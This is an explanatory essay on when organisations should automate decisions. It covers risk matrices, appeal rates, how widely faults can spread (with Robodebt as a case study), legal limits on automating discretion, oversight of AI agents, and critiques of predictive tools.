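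Severity also depends on how long the harm lasts. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) adapts a scale from the UK's National Health Service on which a medium-severity injury adds 4 to 15 days in hospital and a high-severity one adds more than 15 or causes long-term disability. Canada's federal impact levels for automated decisions also consider duration, while European data protection law has a broader category of "legal or similarly significant" effects. A scale defined in days or euros leaves less room for disagreement than one that uses words like "moderate" or "serious".

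The same loss can be trivial for one person and ruinous for another. If two people each lose €120 a week for 37 weeks and then win their appeals, both get back €4,440. But one may have lived on savings and lost a little interest, while the other borrowed the missing money week by week at 40% a year and owes about €630 in interest, which the back payment does not cover. Both also spent time on forms and phone calls.

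UK social security appeals that the tribunal closed in April to June 2026 were 37 weeks old on average, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The tribunal had about 129,000 open cases at the end of June. The IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* reports an average of 18 weeks at the beginning of 2013. With an 18-week wait, the borrower would have owed only about €150 in interest. A backlog in a tribunal that the deciding organisation does not run can therefore make a wrong decision several times more harmful.

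### When few people appeal

An organisation may rate a decision as reversible because the person can appeal. That is a weak reason if few people do.

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a UK benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability and long-term illness. Claimants who disagree with a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it, which typically took about six weeks in April 2026, and can then appeal to a tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions made in England and Wales from 2021 to 2025, of which claimants appealed 7%. The tribunal overturned 65% of the decisions that reached a hearing, but only 3% of all initial decisions.

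The 7% appeal rate covers all decisions, including awards that nobody had reason to challenge. DWP refused 46% of these claims, so even if every appeal came from someone it had refused, only about 15% of the people refused have appealed. Reconsideration changed the award in 16% of completed cases, and 34% of completed cases went on to an appeal, so at least about 60% of the people who got no change did not appeal.

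Reviews of existing PIP awards are closer to the benefit renewals in the earlier example. Claimants appealed 4% of the 2.6 million reviews. The tribunal overturned 80% of the decisions it heard, which was 1% of all reviews. DWP conceded 45% of the appeals before the hearing, so the 1% leaves out many corrections. The low appeal rate is partly good news, since 93% of the people reviewed kept an award.

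None of these percentages measures how often DWP is wrong. The true rate is probably below 80%, because people with strong cases are more likely to persist, and above 1%, because some of them give up.

Few people appeal in American health insurance either. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and they require advance approval for some treatments. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those. That comes to about 380,000 reversals, compared with 3.6 million refusals that nobody challenged. If a quarter of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, those errors would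 outnumber the reversals by more than two to one. KFF cautions that a reversal may mean the first request lacked the right documents, in which case the original refusal may have been reasonable.

The chance of winning also depends on how the appeal works. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, but only 47% in Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in plans that people buy through the federal marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A government watchdog has suggested that this encourages insurers to examine appeals more closely.

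To estimate how reversible its decisions are, an organisation can multiply two shares:

share of wrong decisions put right = share of wrongly decided people who appeal × share of those who win

The more accurate benefits system described earlier wrongly stopped 4,500 people's payments. If 15% of them appeal and 80% of those win, 540 people get their money back and 3,960 do not. An assessor should therefore treat these stops as mostly permanent, even if the rules allow appeals. The agency could reduce the harm by continuing to pay until a challenge is over, or by sending every stop to a second reviewer without waiting for the claimant to ask. Overpayments need their own checks, since hardly anyone appeals when they are paid too much.

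### Why the ratings can mislead

Suppose an organisation's risk matrix sets the boundary between low and high at 50% for probability and €10,000 for severity. A decision with a 45% chance of doing €9,000 of harm is low on both. A decision with a 55% chance of doing €1,000 of harm is high on probability, so the matrix rates it as the greater risk, even though its expected harm is €550 and the first decision's is €4,050.

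Such reversals are a general weakness of the method. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (e.g. less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also put risks of very different sizes in the same category. Matrices perform worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common.

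To see why, put both axes on a scale from 0 to 1, with the boundary at 0.5, and consider hazards that all follow this rule:

frequency = 0.75 − severity

Suppose the severity and frequency of every hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 then has a frequency of 0.35. The matrix rates it low because both values are low, and its risk, which is severity times frequency, is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65. The matrix rates it medium because its frequency is high, but its risk is only 0.065. In this case, every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one. Someone who used the matrix to compare a medium hazard with a low one would always be wrong, while someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in these conditions.

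The conditions are not unusual. Vatanpour and colleagues note that organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious harms, which makes those harms rarer. They tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that people could catch from blood transfusions in Canada, where the more severe infections did tend to be rarer. The matrix's "low" category contained risks that differed a thousandfold, but the matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones. It failed to do this only after the researchers added invented hazards that followed the trend in the real data. Their matrix had 30 cells and scales that rose in tenfold steps, so this result is limited reassurance for anyone using a four-cell matrix.

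The numbers on the axes can also mislead. Many matrices label the levels 1 to 5 even when each level is five times as large as the one before. If an assessor multiplies the labels, a hazard at level 3 on both axes scores 9 and one at levels 1 and 5 scores 5, even though the actual products, 25 × 25 and 1 × 625, are equal. Sutherland and colleagues tested labels that show the real steps (1, 5, 25, 125 and 625) on members of the British public. The average score on 18 questions about comparing flood risks rose from 7.6 to 10.4. In their first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix did not do statistically significantly better on such questions than people who read a short paragraph. These experiments measured how well people understood the risks, not whether experienced risk managers decide better with a matrix.

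*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the labels with ranges and probability distributions. The retailer might estimate that 1% to 4% of its agent's refusals are wrong and that each wrong refusal does €20 to €200 of harm. The expected harm is then between €0.20 and €8 per refusal. This fortyfold range shows how little the retailer knows, which the word "low" would have hidden.

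Defenders of matrices accept much of this criticism. Talbot (2018) concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but values matrices for keeping a workshop on track and directing attention to the biggest risks. He writes that the discussion is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

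This defence is convincing where the alternative is no assessment, as when HMRC staff moved the Child Benefit payroll check. To fill in even a four-cell matrix, someone would have had to rate how bad it is for an eligible family to lose its payments. But the value of the discussion doesn't justify an approval rule such as "automate everything in the low-low cell", because the 45% chance of €9,000 of harm would pass. Assessors could fill in the matrix separately, compare their answers, and calculate a range of expected harm for any decision they placed in different cells or near a boundary.

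## Scale: how many people one fault can reach

A risk matrix rates a single decision, but software may repeat that decision thousands of times a day. Grab, a Singapore company that matches passengers with drivers, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If staff took ten seconds to check each one, Grab would need more than 800 people checking at any moment. According to the PDPC, the company chose a human-out-of-the-loop system partly because people couldn't allocate so many trips so quickly, and partly because a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life. Grab continues to review how well the model performs.

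The argument works because the harm to each passenger is small. If a fault sent more distant drivers for an hour, and each of the 300,000 passengers waited two minutes longer, they would lose 10,000 hours in total, but hardly any of them would lose more than two minutes. Drivers could lose more, because the same software allocates their trips all day. A fault that gave some drivers slightly worse trips every time could noticeably reduce their pay, even though no single allocation did much harm.

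### Scattered errors and common faults

Scale can also count against automation, as the benefits agency's 200,000 renewals show. Suppose officers get 1% of renewals wrong, and a mistake in one case has no bearing on the next. The agency can expect 2,000 wrong decisions a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly total typically strays from that average, is:

√(200,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 45

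In almost every year, the total will be between 1,900 and 2,100.

Now suppose the agency uses software that makes no scattered mistakes but has a 1% chance each year of a common fault that makes every renewal wrong. The average is still 2,000 wrong decisions a year, but the standard deviation is:

200,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 19,900

In 99 years out of 100 nobody gets a wrong decision, and in the remaining year 200,000 people do.

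If every error did the same harm, the expected harm would be equal. But an error probably does more harm when 199,999 others happen at the same time. If the agency can correct 500 cases a week, it can easily keep up with the officers' 38 or so errors a week, provided that people report them, but it would need nearly eight years to correct 200,000.

The agency's own experience would also be a poor guide to the risk. The agency would have a 90% chance of going ten years without an error, and by then its managers might reasonably believe the software was perfect.

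Neither extreme is realistic. Officers share faults too, for instance when a training manual explains a rule wrongly, and software rarely gets every case wrong. Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

Here, n is the number of decisions and p is the error rate. With ρ at only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 1,990, 45 times the figure for independent errors. At this volume, even a slight tendency for errors to occur together makes the bad years much worse.

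Caetano and colleagues point out that an officer who keeps making the same mistake can handle only a limited number of files, whereas one error in an automated process can affect every customer at once. They cite a software update in January 2016 that reportedly drained the batteries of many Nest thermostats and left their owners unable to turn on the heating. A fault in a model that several organisations use can affect even more people.

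### How long a fault runs

A fault that affects only a few cases can still do a lot of damage if it lasts:

wrong decisions = cases per week × share affected × weeks until someone stops it

The agency decides about 3,846 renewals a week. A fault that makes 5% of them wrong produces 5,000 errors if it runs for 26 weeks, but fewer than 400 if someone stops it after two.

Caetano and colleagues describe cases in Australian consumer lending where errors in automated systems persisted for a significant period because no accountable person noticed them or did enough about them. They suggest that staff might have caught similar errors sooner.

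A fault can continue long after people notice it. The fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme became public about four months after the full launch, but the government took almost three more years to end it.

### Robodebt

Robodebt's income averaging went wrong because benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and was then out of work, averaging the annual total reported by their employer would make it appear that they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The benefits they had properly claimed while out of work could then look like overpayments.

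Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, according to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more exact pay details.

Some of the figures people now had to disprove were for work done five years earlier. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would respond online. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts or notifying people of them during the online phase.

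The department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The last stage of a limited release in 2016 covered about 1,000 people. In September, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, contacting as many people each week as officers used to review in a year.

In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, which meant that averaging would decide many of the other cases. The commission found that these results implied that 60% of the planned reviews, or about 520,000, would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). The department launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots.

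Other warnings came from inside and outside the government, as the overview in Tasmanian Times records:

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | A national welfare body and the press reported wrong debts; the press also reported a suicide | Ministers defended the scheme |
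| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was lawful | Officials misled the Ombudsman, whose report endorsed the scheme's rules |
| Before the scheme ended | Members of an appeals tribunal set debts aside because averaging could not prove them | The department dealt with the individual cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concluded that the government could not use averaging in this way | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
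| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, reached much the same conclusion | In November the government stopped raising debts based only on averaging |

By 27 January 2017, the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), puts the final number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000. The two counts don't cover exactly the same phases of the scheme, but they suggest that most of these people would have avoided an unlawful debt if the government had stopped the scheme when the fault became public.

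The commission called the robodebt scheme "neither fair nor legal". It concluded that the decision to remove human intervention was a key factor in the harm, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* (2023).

### Which test would have stopped it

A legal test would have stopped Robodebt before it began, because the scheme was unlawful whether it had 1,000 recipients or 433,000. But officials had the lawyers' warning and kept it out of the Cabinet proposal.

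Comparing savings with harm would probably also have stopped it, if anyone had used the pilot results. The department expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the 866,857 reviews. If the 60% of reviews that produced doubtful debts had brought in 60% of the money, A$660 million of that would have come from people who might not have owed it. Some of them would have owed part of the sum, but taking money from someone who owes nothing is a harm, and the department counted it as a saving.

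A limit on scale would have kept down the number of unlawful debts while people argued about the law. If the department had kept to the officers' old pace of about 385 cases a week, it would have contacted roughly 8,000 people by the end of January 2017. This protection works even if nobody gets the law right in advance, but only if someone with authority looks at the first results before the scheme expands. Robodebt's limited release failed at that step.

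The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. This body could stop a department from assessing its own work, but the Ombudsman's experience suggests that it would also need to see the legal advice and the pilot data. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

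### Whether a common fault is easier to repair

A defender of automation could argue that one common fault is easier to find and repair than thousands of unrelated mistakes. If software applies the same wrong rule to everyone, one correction fixes every future decision, and staff can use the records to find which past cases to reopen. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* uses Robodebt's online phase as a case study but still maintains that well-managed automation can make decisions more accurate and consistent.

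The share of errors that get corrected can matter more than the number of errors. Suppose the officers make 2,000 scattered errors and people get only 12% of them corrected, the share in the earlier example of wrongly stopped benefits. Then 1,760 decisions stay wrong. If a common fault spoils 5,000 decisions but the agency reopens all of them and corrects 95%, only 250 stay wrong.

Robodebt partly supports this argument. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for the affected debts. The University of Wollongong reports that in 2020 the government conceded that about 470,000 of the roughly 567,000 debts that used averaging were false. It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, and it agreed to refund them without making each person prove their case.

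The refunds did not undo the other harm. Information Age reports that people had taken out loans, used credit cards or drawn on their retirement savings to pay. That harm differed from person to person, so nobody could repair it with a single search of the records.

The new settlement that Beach approved in June 2026 therefore lets people choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for most people who had money taken from them, and A$1,000 for those who had nothing taken but can show another loss. People who choose an individual assessment can receive up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, and can also be compensated for other losses.

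The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million from the first settlement. Of the A$548.5 million, A$475 million is for compensation and up to A$60 million is for administration. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so administration could cost A$480 for each of them. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected from October 2026 to March 2027. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, almost 12 years after robodebt's full launch.

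Wrong decisions are easier to identify when they share a fault, provided the organisation is willing to look. Working out how each one affected someone's life is still almost as hard, and there may be hundreds of thousands of people to ask.

### Limiting how far a fault can spread

An organisation can introduce a system in stages. The benefits agency could let the software decide 1,000 renewals, have officers recheck all of them, and then move to 10,000, 50,000 and the full 200,000. A fault that makes every decision wrong would reach 1,000 people at most, and none if the agency waits for the recheck before changing any payments. Rare faults are harder to catch this way. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first stage, and at full scale it would cause about 200 wrong decisions a year.

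The results of a stage also apply only to the process the organisation tested. HMRC's Child Benefit pilot included a payroll check that HMRC moved to the end in the full rollout, and Robodebt's 2015 pilots used staff where the later scheme used an online system. An organisation that changes the software, the data or the staff should test the process again on a small number of cases.

A volume cap limits how many decisions of a certain kind the system can make. Suppose the software normally stops payments in 10% of renewals, or about 385 a week. The agency could cap stops at 450 a week and send any beyond that to officers. If a fault led the software to stop every payment, the cap would limit the stops to 450 a week instead of 3,846. But the software would keep stopping 450 payments a week until someone investigated.

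An automatic halt uses the same number. When stops reach 450 in a week, the software makes no more decisions until a named person has found the cause. The fault that stops every payment would reach 450 people in total. A fault that wrongly stopped an extra 5% of payments would trip the halt within its first week, after about 150 wrong stops. Real workloads vary with the season, so the agency would have to adjust the limit or accept some false alarms.

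Halts of this kind miss faults that leave the total unchanged, such as one that wrongly stops 100 payments a week and wrongly continues another 100. They also require people who can take over. An agency that has let its officers go may feel it has to keep a faulty system running. When Robodebt's online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

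Random audits can find faults that don't change the totals. Suppose the software normally errs in 1% of cases and officers recheck 200 decisions a week. They would expect to find about two errors in a normal week, but about 12 if a fault caused errors in another 5% of cases. If the agency investigates whenever they find seven or more, it has about a 95% chance of catching the fault in its first week, with a false alarm only once every four or five years. At €20 each, the checks cost about €208,000 a year. Stopping the fault after two weeks instead of 26 would prevent roughly 4,600 wrong decisions.

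Auditors need evidence that the software did not supply. The Ombudsman's 2017 report found that Robodebt's debts were accurate given the available information, but the fault was in that information. An officer who repeated the income averaging would have got the same wrong answer, but could have found the error by asking for payslips.

### AI agents and their supervisors

IMDA warned in May 2026 that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but arithmetic shows why it is plausible. If an agent takes 30 actions a minute and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, that person can check one action in ten. With 50 such agents, the share falls to one in 500.

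IMDA recommends requiring human approval only for significant steps, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and introducing agents gradually while monitoring them. The latest version of its guidance also advises care with updates, because a small change can have an outsized effect as a system becomes more complex. Agents that share a model and a set of instructions can share a fault, even if they don't all respond to it identically.

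Approval limits for single actions do not limit the total. The retailer in the earlier example let its agent pay refunds of up to €50 without approval. If a fault or fraud led the agent to pay 10,000 wrong refunds overnight, the retailer could lose €500,000 even if every payment was within the limit. A second limit in the payment software, of €5,000 a day across all refunds, would stop the agent after 100 payments of €50, and staff could investigate in the morning.

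## Routine decisions: which repeated cases are alike enough to automate

Repetition spreads a fault, but it is also the main reason that automation pays, because more decisions share the cost of building the system. Frequent decisions are also easier to check. If an organisation checks n randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the underlying error rate is below roughly:

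3 ÷ n

A licensing board that decided all 50 of its applications correctly in a year could conclude only that its error rate is probably below 6%. A benefits agency that checked 3,000 renewals and found no mistakes could conclude that its rate is probably below 0.1%.

A common decision also produces more outcomes to learn from, although the organisation usually sees only some of them. A lender finds out whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have.

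A large number of cases does not make them alike. Judges decide many asylum and immigration claims, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, cites studies that found extreme differences between judges even when courts assigned the cases at random. Software could remove those differences by treating every claim the same way, but someone would first have to decide which judges were right.

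### Checking how alike the cases are

An agency can start by giving the same 1,000 files to two experienced officers, who decide them separately. Suppose each officer would stop 100 payments, and they agree on 910 files. That sounds reassuring, but they would agree on about 820 by chance, because each of them continues 90% of payments. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

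kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two officers agree on 91% of payments, but they would agree on 82% by chance, so their agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The problem is clearer among the stops, where one officer would continue 45 of the 100 payments that the other would stop. The agency might reasonably automate the decision to keep paying and leave the stops to people.

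Even high agreement can mislead, because staff may all ignore the same facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of American trademark cases, in which courts claim to weigh up to 13 factors to assess whether consumers would confuse two brands, but only two seemed to affect the results. Software that used those two could match the judges closely while skipping most of the legal test.

The agency should therefore also count how often officers depart from the written rule, and ask why. Suppose they do so in 600 of 5,000 files. If 480 of those involve a hospital stay or a late payslip from an employer, the agency can add both situations to the rule. The other 120 might have 90 different reasons that nobody could have listed in advance, so an officer should decide those cases.

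Some departures should be eliminated, and an agency that copied every common one into its software could make a prejudice permanent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences.

The agency also needs to know how long the unusual cases take. If 95% of renewals take ten minutes each and the other 5% take three hours, the unusual ones use up almost half of the officers' time:

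| | Cases a year | Time per case | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renewals | 190,000 | 10 minutes | 31,667 hours |
| Unusual renewals | 10,000 | 3 hours | 30,000 hours |

Automating the ordinary renewals would then save about €1.9 million a year, instead of the €3.8 million the agency expected from automating all of them. The agency would also have to recognise the unusual ones before an officer had read them.

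These measurements become harder once the software is running, because staff no longer decide the ordinary cases. The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems*, guidance for public bodies in New South Wales, recommends regularly holding back a random sample of cases for people to decide independently of the system. The agency can then repeat the comparison every year.

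### Written rules, past judgments and forecasts

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish between automating a written rule, the past judgments of staff and a forecast. Each needs a different justification.

Automating a written rule makes sense if the rule is sound and covers the facts that matter. Software then applies it the same way to everyone, whichever office they go to. But *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes several ways this can go wrong. If a policy is vague, programmers may end up settling questions they have no authority to settle. The software may also have bugs. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some 20 years on evidence from a faulty computer system. And the software can use only the facts it has a field for. In one assessment for state-funded care, a form asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none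 because the person was an amputee.

Training a model to copy past judgments is useful when staff judge well but can't fully explain how. A model trained on thousands of marked essays may even out the differences between strict and lenient teachers. The organisation needs evidence that the past judgments were good as well as consistent, because the model will also learn any prejudice the staff share. The model may also give the same answers as staff for different reasons, as essay software does when it rewards sophisticated vocabulary, and then fail on cases that no teacher would find difficult.

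A forecast can be more accurate than staff judgment. If doctors overlook an early sign of disease in medical images, a model trained to copy their diagnoses will miss it too, but a model trained on which patients later fell ill might detect it. To use forecasting, an organisation must also state what it is trying to achieve. Research cited in the same chapter found that American housing authorities often put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens and rarely explain why.

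However, a forecast is useful only if it predicts the right outcome. One American healthcare system used software that predicted patients' future healthcare costs to find candidates for a programme of extra care. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software underestimated how much the programme would help them. If the healthcare system wanted to improve health, it could fix this by predicting illness instead of cost. But if it really wanted to save money, the predictions were already accurate enough, and it would have to change its goal.

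### Where the law leaves room for judgement

German administrative law makes similarity between cases a legal condition for automation. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, as given in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is the freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegal building. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is leeway in judging whether the conditions are met, as when examiners mark a state examination.

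Section 10a of Germany's broadcasting fee law, *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* ("fully automated issuing of notices"), lets regional broadcasters send out fee notices without a person deciding each one, provided that nothing is left to judgement.

Austria started from a stricter position. The Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a 2026 draft law, state that existing law requires a human to approve every administrative decision, even where the answer follows directly from the facts. The draft would allow fully automated written decisions to make procedures more efficient.

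Australian guidance gives more help with recognising discretion. Suppose the law says an agency must stop a benefit if the claimant's savings exceed €20,000. Once the agency knows the savings, it has nothing left to weigh. But if the law says the agency *may* stop the benefit of someone who has not made reasonable efforts to find work, an official has to decide what counts as reasonable and whether stopping the money is right for this person. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that legislators write discretion into laws so that officials can take account of unique circumstances, and that officials should decide how much weight each one deserves.

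The guide advises agencies to get independent external legal advice before automating discretionary decisions, because Australian courts have not clearly settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. One danger is fettering, which means applying fixed criteria to cases that the law requires someone to decide on their merits. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies that want a bill drafted that Senate committees will look for this danger in any provision that authorises automated decisions. Its examples of decisions that need judgement include whether to open an investigation and whether someone has made reasonable efforts. The NSW Ombudsman is firmer, and tells agencies to assume that they can never fully automate a discretionary decision.

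An agency can still automate part of such a decision. Software could check the claimant's savings while an officer decides the question of reasonable efforts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also suggests systems that set out the factors an officer should consider and require the officer to record reasons.

A test for discretion doesn't measure harm, though. Robodebt's income averaging was arithmetic, so it would probably have passed a test for discretion alone. The law could also impose a severe penalty automatically based on a simple fact. The organisation would still have to consider how bad a mistake would be and how many people it could affect.

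### Whether language models change the answer

The Australian advice builds on principles from 2004, when software could follow rules but could not make much sense of a claimant's letter. A language model can understand such a letter, so it could notice that someone missed a deadline because of an operation, even if the form has no box for operations. It could also use an assessor's note about an amputation. This greatly weakens the objection that software ignores whatever its designers didn't foresee.

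Access to the whole file might also improve forecasts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that machine learning brings its largest gains with rich material such as text, audio and video. Courts' tools for predicting reoffending mostly rely on a few simple facts, such as age and criminal record, which may be why newer methods have not consistently beaten older statistical ones.

But extra information helps only if the decision-maker gives it the right weight. A 2025 study described in the review looked at 62 judges who had more information about defendants than a bail algorithm did and could override its recommendations. The judges who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct.

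Software can make the same mistake as the weaker judges. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a tool that assessed job candidates from video. When investigators digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to the same recording, the tool gave it a much higher score.

An agency could test a language model in a similar way. It could run the model on the 1,000 files that its officers decided, then change details that should not matter, such as the claimant's spelling, and see whether any answers change. It should also change details that should matter and check that the answers change. If the model's answers match each officer's about as often as the officers' answers match each other, the model is a fair imitation of another officer. It would not settle the 45 disputed stops, because a third answer doesn't establish which of the first two was correct.

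Even a model that passed these tests would not satisfy the German condition, which depends on whether the law leaves room for judgement, not on how well a machine could exercise it. The condition makes sense because a law that gives an official discretion also makes someone answerable for how much a claimant's illness or bad luck should count. A model also gives these things some weight, but possibly not one that anybody in authority chose. A legislature that trusted such a model could change the law. Until then, the model could find the relevant passages and draft a recommendation for an officer, provided the officer really makes the decision.

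### The case against forecasting people's futures

Some researchers think the burden of proof should be much heavier for forecasts than for other automation. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They argue that such systems should count as illegitimate unless the developer can justify them.

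The researchers went through 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and chose eight that were widely used and had serious consequences. Each predicts something measurable in place of what the organisation wants to know. The last column of this table counts how many of seven shortcomings the researchers could support with direct evidence about that system:

| System | What the organisation wants to know | What the system predicts | Direct evidence |
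|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | 6 of 7 |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or several referrals within two years | 6 of 7 |
| HireVue (hiring) | Job performance | Success after joining a firm | 3 of 7 |
| EAB Navigate (universities) | Dropping out | Varies, e.g. enrolment the next autumn | 2 of 7 |
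| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone would assess the user as high-risk | 2 of 7 |
| Optum ImpactPro (healthcare) | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | 2 of 7 |
| Upstart (loans) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | 1 of 7 |
| Velogica (life insurance) | Insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | 0 of 7 |

One shortcoming is the reliance on a substitute measure. Re-arrest, for instance, depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Another is that even a good prediction can lead to a bad decision. For example, setting a higher bail because someone seems likely to reoffend can make them more likely to do so.

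The data may also come from the wrong population. Some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, an American bail tool, have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in its training data. The tool therefore exaggerates the danger there, and courts detain too many people.

Many outcomes are also hard to predict from any data. Researchers use the AUC to measure how well a tool predicts an outcome. It is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a random person who will have the outcome than to one who won't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. Epic, a healthcare technology company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning tool, but a study of the tool in practice found 0.63.

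Some differences between groups are mathematically unavoidable. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people, and in each group 60% of those it labels "high risk" reoffend, as do 20% of those it labels "low risk". In a group where 500 people reoffend, the tool must label 750 as high-risk, including 300 of the 500 who don't reoffend. In a group where 300 people reoffend, it must label 250 as high-risk, including 100 of the 700 who don't. The labels mean the same thing in both groups, yet the false-positive rate is 60% in the first and 14% in the second. Even with a better algorithm, someone has to decide whether it matters more that the labels mean the same thing or that the false-positive rates are equal.

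The remaining shortcomings concern how people respond. Those affected need an explanation and a way to correct mistakes, and providing these costs some of the money that automation was meant to save. None of the eight systems seemed to do this adequately. People also change their behavior in response to a score. For example, one proposed formula would have allocated kidneys according to how long patients were likely to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a young age would have had a better chance of a transplant, so they would have had less incentive to look after their kidneys.

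Wang and colleagues present all 56 combinations of system and shortcoming as supported by evidence, but only 22 have direct evidence, and 12 of those concern COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. The other 34 rest on evidence from similar systems or on the researchers' own analysis, partly because some companies disclose little. The eight systems were also chosen for their importance, so they can't show how common the problems are among forecasts in general.

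That uncertainty supports their main proposal, that developers and the organisations using their tools should have to prove their case. The developer usually has the data that would settle the matter, while the people subject to the decisions rarely do. The researchers supply 27 questions, and a developer without satisfactory answers should not be allowed to proceed. They accept that the need for justification is weaker for a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday than for a public body imposing a burden on people who can't go elsewhere.

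### Whether human forecasts are better

Defenders of forecasting tools can reply that judges and interviewers also make predictions, often badly. In a 2018 study of bail decisions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as defendants with a 48% risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses. In simulations, a machine-learning model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. A later analysis of the same data estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

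Those figures come from a model that researchers built, and most courts use simpler tools. American pretrial tools have AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. When a 2025 study compared the Public Safety Assessment with judges working alone, the tool made more mistakes and was unnecessarily harsh. So the answer depends on the tool as well as on the judges.

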